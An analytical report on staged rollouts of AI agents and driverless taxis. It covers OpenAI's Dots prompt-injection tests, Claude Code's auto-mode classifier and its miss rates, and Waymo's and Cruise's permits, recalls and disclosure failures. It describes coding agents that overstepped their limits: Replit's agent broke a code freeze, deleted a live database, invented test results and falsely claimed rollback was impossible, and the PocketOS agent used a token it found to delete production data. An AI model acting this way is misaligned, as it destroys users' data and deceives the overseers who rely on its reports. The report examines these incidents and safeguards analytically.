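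Developers also hope to respond to attacks quickly. When Atlas came out in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had prioritised systems for identifying and blocking attack campaigns. A security researcher's response, mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), objects that attackers can now generate new prompts automatically, so blocking them one after another is no defence. That seems too dismissive, since an attack that works for a day does less damage than one that works for a month, but somebody has to notice an attack before developers can respond to it.

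### OpenAI's path from Operator to Dots

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used websites for people, in January 2025. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with Deep Research, a tool for gathering and analysing information. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes it as a system that chooses among tools and works on its own computer. The Decoder notes that Operator couldn't analyse data and Deep Research couldn't interact with websites, so the combined agent had a wider scope than either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* reports that Plus, Pro and Team subscribers could use it.

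OpenAI was more gradual with Dots, which can work for long periods without a new request. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the rollout began on 29 September 2026 with adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had to wait, and Enterprise customers got a trial version that was off by default. Forlini reports in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026) that a Dot had to ask before changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software.

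OpenAI published evidence for this first step. In 100 test runs, it sent Dots 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks, and recorded no successful attacks. In another 2,638 attempts, an automated attacker revised its emails in response to what the Dot did, and none succeeded. A single automated system wrote all 16,600 attack emails, so they may not be independent. If they were, the rule of three would put the success rate below about one in 5,500. If each long run counts as one trial instead, up to 3% of runs could include a successful attack.

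Human testers found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and retested some of the scenarios. It launched Dots with some known vulnerabilities, arguing that exploiting them usually required a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. That argument gets weaker as the audience grows, because having more potential victims can justify more preparation by attackers.

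Another test measured how well Dots kept to the limits of each task as the number of tasks grew. Testers flagged 8.6% of samples for exceeding what the user had authorised when there were five other tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe, but a subscriber who gives a Dot many tasks in a row may see more of them than one who tries it briefly.

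OpenAI then expanded what Dots could do for existing users. On 28 October it began letting some Pro subscribers in the United States text with their Dots. In November, according to OpenAI (2026), it began offering the Wallet payment feature to US Pro subscribers. Keeping both steps within the Pro plan made the effects of the new abilities easier to isolate than if OpenAI had expanded to other plans at the same time, although it was also changing the models behind Dots around then.

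The December expansion to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, also covered the European countries that OpenAI had left out. Together with the new way of signing in to websites, it increased both exposure and scope. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI had started sending some tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol two weeks earlier. The September safety tests mainly covered Dots running on GPT-6 Astra, so they are weaker evidence about the December service. OpenAI may well have repeated them, but the results it gave reporters were about cost and performance on everyday tasks such as ordering groceries.

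### What determined the timing

The September launch of Dots depended on safety evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient. Safety also affected the choice of model, since TechSpot reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra less than a day earlier.

Computing capacity seems to have determined the December date. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told Fortune that a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency, and OpenAI announced its efficiency gains a month later. The company also said that work with Pro subscribers had made Dots more reliable and capable. It did not tell reporters that it had been waiting for any safety result. Forlini suggested in September that strict privacy laws might explain the delay in Europe, but OpenAI gave no reason in its release notes.

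Anthropic explicitly tied its November expansion and the 2026 general release to better defences. Its release notes for the two September steps and the December one list new features, but no safety condition and no reason why Max subscribers came first. Computing costs may have been a reason, as they were for Dots, or Anthropic may have wanted to reward its highest-paying customers. The closest it came to a public threshold was its August promise to get attack rates "much closer to zero", with no number or test specified.

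## Coding agents that gain permission to act without approval

Anthropic and OpenAI decided when to give their browser agents more users and abilities. Users of coding agents, which write and run software, often make that decision themselves, sometimes without realising it. In three incidents in 2025 and 2026, a coding agent deleted something important using access that its operators hadn't meant to give it or didn't know it had.

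### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a service that lets people build applications by describing them to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts his posts about it. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent had been concealing bugs with invented data and false test reports. Then it deleted his live database, which, according to SaaStr, held 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles.

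Lemkin had declared a code freeze and had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model, and Replit's software didn't enforce it. Lemkin's team also didn't know that Replit used a single database for both testing and the published application. When some queries returned no data, the agent ran destructive commands on what turned out to be the live records. It later wrote that it had panicked. A language model composes such explanations afterwards, so they are weak evidence of what caused the action.

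The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back because it had destroyed every version, but the rollback worked. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the claim. A company that judges an early stage of a rollout by the agent's own reports could also believe a false one, and count a failure as a success.

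Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the company introduced separate databases for development and live use, at first in beta. It also improved its restore functions, gave the agent access to the documentation, and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separate databases are the most important change, because they protect live data even when the agent ignores an instruction. A planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze once the agent is working again, and on 20 July the agent broke another freeze within seconds.

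The invented test results were already a warning during the trial. If the rollout had included a rule against false reports, the agent would have lost its access to live data when Lemkin discovered them.

### Amazon's Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that shows customers their costs. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not required a second person's approval, though they normally would.

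Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

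In both accounts, the agent had more scope than it should have had. In Amazon's version, the cause was one faulty setting, so a good record with Kiro under the intended settings would still be valid but would not cover this case. In the employees' version, agents routinely inherited their operators' permissions, so Kiro's scope depended on who was using it. A clean record with junior engineers would then be weak evidence about its use by someone with access to everything.

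Amazon also said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. The access setting would have let a person or another tool make the same deletion, but the agent still had to choose it. To know whether agents make such choices more often than people, Amazon would need to compare the two with the same access. It said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents about a later "trend of incidents" at first named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that Amazon removed the reference before the meeting.

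### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion that Lambert recounts happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder gave a detailed account (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The coding tool Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment when it had a problem with its login details. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

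Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's project rules also forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but like Lemkin's freeze, those rules relied on the model to follow them.

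Even a long, uneventful record in staging would have been poor evidence here. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 staging sessions without trouble, but its login details fail in only ten of them. Only those ten sessions show what it does when it lacks access. Even if it behaved well in all ten, it could still go looking for other credentials in about a quarter of such sessions.

An agent's real scope includes both what its settings list and whatever it can reach with credentials it finds. PocketOS thought its agent was confined to staging, so it would have counted the agent's sessions as evidence about that narrower scope.

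### How users widen permissions one session at a time

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files, but users could turn these requests off. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, by watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but interruptions protect against fewer failures than approvals do. At PocketOS, for example, someone would have had to react within nine seconds. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with danger. Claude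 classified 32% of them as supplying missing context or corrections, and 17% as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive.

Users also let the agent work longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits were changing as well as the models. On Anthropic's service for developers, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones.

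The study covers only one company's models, and Claude, which did the classifying, often overestimated how much people were involved. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and those with bad experiences may have stopped using the product. Some of the rise may also come from users who always wanted fewer approval requests and eventually found the setting. The study doesn't compare the harm done in sessions with and without approval.

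Each user has only a small record of an agent's behavior. Suppose 100,000 people each complete 50 sessions with an agent that causes a serious failure once in 10,000 sessions. About 99.5% of them will have seen no serious failure, and many will reasonably feel that they can stop approving every step. But by the rule of three, 50 clean sessions are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%, which is 600 times the true rate. Together, these users have had about 500 serious failures. No single user can see that total, but the developer could count the failures if they were visible and users reported them.

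There is also no stage at which anybody checks the change. Each user changes their own settings, so the developer sets no date, chooses no baseline group and defines no condition for moving on. The users' approvals may also have hidden some of the agent's mistakes in earlier sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let certain commands run without asking. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

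### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions such as reading files go ahead immediately, while a second model, a classifier, reviews riskier ones before they run. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't influence its decision. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

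Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to the newsletter *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* (2026). It was a research preview at first, and Anthropic advised using it in isolated environments, according to a second newsletter item with the same headline. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users had chosen another setting. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same plans.

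Anthropic published error rates both at launch and before the change of default. An outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes, gave a much worse result:

| What the testers used | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
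| Real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11%; the testers missed 86% |
| Attacks hidden in content the agent reads | 720 attempts in 72 scenarios | None succeeded |
| Ambiguous requests in the outside test | 128 | Missed 81% |

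The miss rate depends on the kind of danger. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use because it comes from real mistakes, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, the user might have approved a similar but smaller action earlier.

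Whether auto mode makes an agent safer depends on the reviewer it replaces. If an agent attempted 100 dangerous actions, auto mode, with a 17% miss rate, would let through 17. A reviewer who performed like the paid testers would let through 86, and a careful one who caught 95% would let through five. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

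By August, Anthropic argued that few people review an agent's requests carefully. Users approved 97% of requests, and testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a company's database. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, though, and people who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work.

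Even so, auto mode is a better-tested way to widen scope than thousands of private decisions by individual users. Anthropic made the change on a known date and measured the failures that approval was meant to prevent. The March preview mostly included people who wanted fewer interruptions, while the August default also reached careful reviewers who hadn't changed their settings. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its published figures cover Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about the other apps, where a dangerous action may involve an email or a shared document.

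### Why a rollback does not undo an action

If auto mode starts approving harmful actions, Anthropic can change the default back, but as with the email agent's flag, this doesn't undo what agents have already done. Deleted data can be recovered only if another copy exists. After a mistaken email, a company can only send a correction. It can recover a mistaken payment only if the supplier or a bank agrees to return the money.

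Restoring old data can also create new errors. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Its newest customers were then missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them, and Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. Car rental businesses had no record of bookings for the people arriving that Saturday to collect vehicles. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data after this disruption, apparently in full.

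If a purchasing agent pays an invoice at noon and engineers later restore the database to its state at 11 a.m., the invoice will appear unpaid and the agent could pay it again. A talk summary from AI Engineer describes a partial remedy, in which the software saves a record of each completed step and reuses the saved result after a restart. If the payment goes through but the record is lost, the payment service has to detect the duplicate.

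### Making early failures recoverable

Backups help with deletion and corruption, provided the agent can't delete them too. PocketOS's volume backups became unavailable along with the data, though Railway also kept separate copies for disasters. Backups must also go back further than the time it takes to notice a problem. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan get seven days of history for live databases. That is enough to recover from a sudden deletion, but if an agent had been changing prices unnoticed for a month, every version in that history would contain changed prices.

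A separate test environment keeps an agent's mistakes away from live data. It also produces useful evidence, because engineers can count attempted deletions there, and these do little harm. Replit's separate databases should prevent a repeat of Lemkin's case. But PocketOS already had a staging environment, and the agent used a token that worked everywhere to act outside it, so each environment needs its own credentials. A test environment also can't show how customers or suppliers would react to the agent's actions, so its record won't include those failures.

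Delaying an action gives people time to cancel it. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, deleted them immediately. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the API, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says an "overeager agent" can no longer destroy data with a single request. How much the delay helps depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake. An archive deleted on a Friday afternoon could be gone before anybody opens it on Monday. If the time to notice is exponentially distributed with an average of 12 hours, people will notice 98% of mistakes within 48 hours. If the average is ten days, they will notice only 18% in that time.

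The same method works for emails and payments if the delay comes before they leave the company. The delay makes the agent slower, which matters little for an invoice due next month but rules out an urgent reply. The company can also use delays to learn how the agent would behave without them. If owners cancel 30 of an agent's 1,000 scheduled deletions, the company learns, without losing any data, that at least 3% were probably mistakes.

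Spending limits cap losses but don't recover money. If each of 1,000 customers in a canary allows the agent $500 a day, the agent can lose at most $3.5 million in a week, and no more than $3,500 for any one customer. The limit has to cover total spending as well as single payments, because 50 mistaken payments of $100 cost as much as one of $5,000. Under a $500 limit, the agent can't complete a $50,000 payment, so a clean record doesn't show that it would handle one correctly. Before raising the limit, the company should review any logged payments that the limit blocked.

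## How Waymo, Zoox and Cruise expanded driverless service

Delays and backups can make a software agent's mistakes recoverable, but nothing can undo a driverless taxi's collision. Robotaxi companies have therefore expanded their services over years rather than weeks, and in California they need permits for most of the steps. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the longest record. It completed more than 14 million trips in 2025 (Waymo, *2025 year in review*, 2025) and now operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Amazon owns Zoox, and General Motors (GM) owned Cruise, which no longer runs a taxi service.

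### The phases and California's permits

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. A company usually starts with a trained person in the driver's seat and removes that person before it invites passengers.

| Phase | Who is in the car | Permission needed in California |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained driver who can take over | Testing permit |
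| Driverless testing | Nobody | Driverless testing permit, after 50,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Employee rides | The company's staff, sometimes with guests | Driverless testing permit |
| Invited public | Selected riders, who pay nothing | Driverless testing permit and a permit for unpaid passenger pilots |
| Open service | Anyone, for a fare | Deployment permit, after 50,000 driverless miles, and a permit to charge fares |

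Two state agencies issue these permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers. CPUC (2026) traces its role in permitting to a 2018 decision on fare-free pilot programs and a later decision on fares.

The mileage figures come from rules that the California DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 and summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company running ordinary cars now needs at least 100,000 test miles in total before it can offer a driverless commercial service (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The old rules had no such requirement, so Waymo and Cruise expanded without it.

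Zoox has followed the same order with a vehicle that has no steering wheel. In February 2023 it began carrying employees between its offices in Foster City, California, and in September 2025 it opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas. A shuttle on a short fixed route makes many trips but encounters few new situations, because it passes through the same junctions every time. Its record is therefore weak evidence about a service in another city, even one that uses the same vehicle. California also requires vehicles without manual controls to meet every federal safety standard or have an exemption, regardless of how many trips they have completed.

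### What the test miles show

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to get new approval from the department before it extends its service to a new type of road or a new area, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or changes its hours. The company must first drive another 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires the same number of miles before a company widens a driverless test, but those miles must be driven with a safety driver.

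A company can multiply the size of its fleet or replace its driving software without completing the 25,000 miles, because neither change is on the list of those that need approval. This is roughly the reverse of ordinary software practice, which restricts new code and wider exposure until they have been tested.

By the rule of three, 25,000 miles without a certain kind of failure would put its rate below about one in 8,300 miles. If the company then drove 100,000 miles a day on the new roads, there could still be up to about 12 failures a day. The first 50,000 driverless miles are hardly more informative about rare events, but they are useful for finding gross faults, such as a car that can't handle the local junctions.

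A rare fault sometimes shows up in a small test fleet too. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after its driving system shut down. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) attributes the shutdown to a combination of rare rounding errors. The recall that followed covered only three vehicles. Pony.ai was lucky to find the fault so early, because such a fault would usually stay hidden until many more cars had it.

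The DMV therefore asks for evidence besides miles driven. Applicants must report collisions, sudden braking and cars that got stuck during testing. They must also describe a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. It must cover failures of parts, cyber-attacks, the company's operations, the artificial intelligence, and the "safety of the intended function", which concerns hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. For a change of scope, the supporting data may come from road tests or simulation.

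The department must then be satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington notes the rules leave undefined. It can refuse an application on this judgment even if the applicant has met the mileage requirement.

Before these rules existed, Waymo committed in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) to basing each move into a new environment on its safety methods as a whole. After approving a move, it also monitors the cars to see whether they meet the measures it based the approval on. This monitoring is important because it treats the approval as a forecast that later driving can prove wrong.

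### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety. The death rate for American drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel the 275 million miles mentioned earlier without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites the same figure. At the 2024 rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance would be 250 million miles.

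A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths before the cars went on sale. Fleets have since grown, and 4,488 cars, the number in one of Waymo's latest recalls, would need only 13 or 14 months to cover that distance if each drove 150 miles a day.

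But the calculation assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The California State Assembly's paper counts two deaths in crashes that companies testing or running driverless cars have reported since 2021. A robotaxi can be in a fatal crash without causing it, for example when a speeding driver hits it and other cars while it is stopped at a red light. Anyone comparing robotaxis with human drivers has to decide whether to count such deaths and apply the same rule to both.

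The number is also calculated as if nobody knew anything about the cars beforehand. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that nobody develops a car without abundant precautions. The researcher and several colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving can add to the confidence engineers already have.

Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that their cars would cause five deaths per 100 million miles, and a 90% chance that they would cause 0.5. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance that the higher rate is correct falls to about 1.2%. If the engineers had started at 50%, it would fall only to 9.5%. This method lets them conclude more from the same road miles, but much of the result then depends on simulation, test-track work and engineering analysis, and on how honestly the engineers turned that evidence into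 their starting estimate.

Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through October 2023. Using crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, it found that the cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo later extended the comparison to more than 50 million miles.

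If human drivers had three injury crashes per million miles, they would be expected to have about 21 over 7.14 million miles, which is enough to reveal a large difference between them and Waymo's cars. They would be expected to have only 0.08 deaths, so even if Waymo's cars had driven those miles without a death, their true death rate could have been almost 40 times the human rate.

The comparison has other limits. The people who made it were all Waymo employees, though they used reports that outsiders can also examine. Many minor human crashes never reach the police, while robotaxi companies must report small bumps, so a fair study can include only crashes that both kinds of record would contain. Waymo's driverless cars had not begun freeway trips by October 2023, so the 7.14 million miles provide no evidence about how they drive on freeways without a person at the wheel.

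A crash comparison also leaves out failures that don't cause a crash, which account for most of Waymo's publicly known problems since late 2025.

### Waymo's first year of public freeway rides

In January 2024 Waymo announced driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, with its employees as the first riders. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) cites millions of earlier freeway miles by cars and trucks with a specialist on board. The California Public Utilities Commission approved freeway driving that March, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, but Waymo limited freeway rides to employees and their guests for well over a year.

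Waymo began public driverless trips on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area on 12 November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that the service ran around the clock and was offered first to riders who had opted in to new features. In KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*, a Waymo executive called the milestone a testament to the maturity of the company's operations.

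This rollout was slow compared with most software releases. The scope had already widened during the employee phase, so the public launch mainly increased exposure, and a good record from the employee phase should carry over fairly well to that kind of change.

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars passing signs that marked a ramp as closed. In June, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A robotaxi recall usually involves a formal notice to NHTSA and a software update, without a trip to a workshop.

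The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and restricted its freeway service elsewhere while it evaluated the cars' performance.

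The employee phase may have been too small to reveal the problem. Suppose a car wrongly enters a closed lane once in two million freeway miles. An employee programme of 500,000 miles would have a 22% chance of including at least one such error, while a public service that drives 100,000 freeway miles a day would have one about every 20 days. The employee programme's chance would have been lower still if employees mostly travelled during ordinary working hours and road crews mostly closed lanes at night.

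Mistakes can cluster in a fleet, as they did when three cars entered the same closure. Cars with identical software are likely to repeat an error at the same spot until somebody changes the software, the map or the cones, whereas one human driver may misread a row of cones that the next reads correctly. The three incursions are therefore closer to one failure than to three independent ones.

The months before November were weak evidence that the first correction had worked. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports the DMV's view that the new incidents happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. At a rate of one incident per two million miles, a service driving 100,000 miles a day with the fault still unfixed would have a 22% chance of going 30 days without an incident. Restrictions that keep the cars away from construction zones would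 make a clean record even more likely, but that record would not show how the cars would behave once the restrictions ended.

Later in November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the total as 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's entire fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871 vehicles and says Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes. Waymo can regain its freeway permission when it satisfies the DMV that its corrections are effective. The rules call for it to submit data but don't specify a number of miles.

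### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus extends its stop sign and flashes its red lights. In 2025 NHTSA investigated Waymo cars that had driven past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo reported no collisions and said it had finished installing corrective software on 17 November. It filed a recall in December. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

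On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall's software correction had worked (Chen 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said most of the reported incidents happened after the software was in place. The correction may still have helped, since the period after it was longer, the fleet was growing, and people may have become more alert to the problem. NHTSA would need to know how often the cars encountered stopped buses before and after the correction to tell how much they improved.

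A small fleet meets few stopped school buses. If each of 50 cars meets one every ten school days, the fleet has 100 encounters in four school weeks. If the cars wrongly pass the bus in 1% of encounters, there is a 63% chance of at least one violation in that time. With 3,000 cars, the same error rate would average three violations every school day. A trial in July would have no encounters, however many miles the cars covered.

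A short test after the correction would also have been hard to interpret. If the new software had removed three-quarters of the violations, leaving a rate of 0.25%, those 50 cars would have had a 78% chance of going four weeks without a violation. If it had changed nothing, the chance would have been 37%, so a clean result would have been only about twice as likely with a partial fix as with no improvement.

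Somebody also has to notice a violation before it can be counted. A passenger looking at a phone may not realise that the car has broken the law, and the trip ends normally. If the car doesn't recognise that the bus's stop sign applies to it, its log may contain nothing unusual. The only evidence may be footage from the bus's camera or a complaint from its driver, so the detection rate partly depends on people outside the company.

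### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's paper. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo has since updated its software to help its cars handle traffic lights that are out.

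The paper doesn't explain why so many cars stopped for so long. One likely reason is that driverless cars request advice from remote staff when they can't handle a situation, and a blackout makes many of them do so at once. Suppose 800 cars each send a request once every two hours, for a total of 400 an hour, and 20 staff can answer 600 an hour. If failed traffic lights make each car send a request every ten minutes, the total rises to 4,800 an hour, and the queue grows by 4,200 an hour.

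In the same blackout, a test fleet of 50 cars would make 300 requests an hour, which the same 20 staff could handle without a queue. With proportionally fewer staff, a queue would form, but only if the blackout happened during the test. If a city has a blackout on this scale once every five years, a six-month phase has about a 10% chance of including one. Fifty stalled cars would also be only a local nuisance, whereas hundreds can block the routes that ambulances need.

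To find this fault, the company needs another blackout or a realistic simulation of one, because more driving on ordinary days wouldn't improve the odds. Engineers can switch off every traffic signal in a simulation, but the queue will appear only if the simulation includes the remote staff as well as the cars.

### Cruise's driving failure and its failure to disclose

Cruise began carrying employees without a driver in San Francisco in 2021 and opened the rides to the public in 2022. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed it to charge for rides at all hours. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and, in one case, collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could formally only suspend a permit, revoke it or leave it unchanged, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

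The city already knew about these problems. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority had asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's expansion, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that drove erratically or obstructed traffic, in some cases for hours. The evidence before expansion therefore included known problems, but officials disagreed about how serious they were, and a larger trial could not have settled that disagreement.

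On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Cruise describes this second collision as unavoidable. The car's software classified it as a side impact rather than a frontal one, and the car then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

Pulling out of the way can be sensible after a minor side impact, because a stopped car may cause another crash. The car's driving error was to pull over without establishing where the pedestrian was. Years of road testing might never include a person thrown under the car by somebody else. Engineers who think of such a case can create it in simulation or with a dummy on a test track.

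Cruise's failure to disclose came after the crash. In January 2024, it released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. According to Fortune (2024), the lawyers found that Cruise had intended to show regulators the full video of the crash, but connection problems prevented this in some meetings. Its staff never said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, preferring to let the video "speak for itself". Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video because it was preoccupied with blaming the human driver.

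In the California State Assembly paper's harsher account, Cruise allegedly paused the video before the dragging. In either account, an official could have left a meeting believing that the robotaxi had been unable to avoid a collision and had then stopped. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits later that month.

*On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the firm's report leaves out GM's internal discussions. These are reasons to be cautious about the report's account of who knew what, but there is less reason to doubt its criticism of Cruise, which was hardly in the client's interest. A CPUC judge also directed Cruise to submit the report with its proposed settlement (Cruise, 2024), so the company could not treat it as private.

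New software might have corrected the driving fault, but it could not have restored confidence in Cruise's earlier reports, because a company that leaves the worst part out of one report may have left things out of others. Every estimate of a failure rate in a staged rollout depends on such reports. Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a human driver, and GM decided in 2024 to stop funding the robotaxi service.

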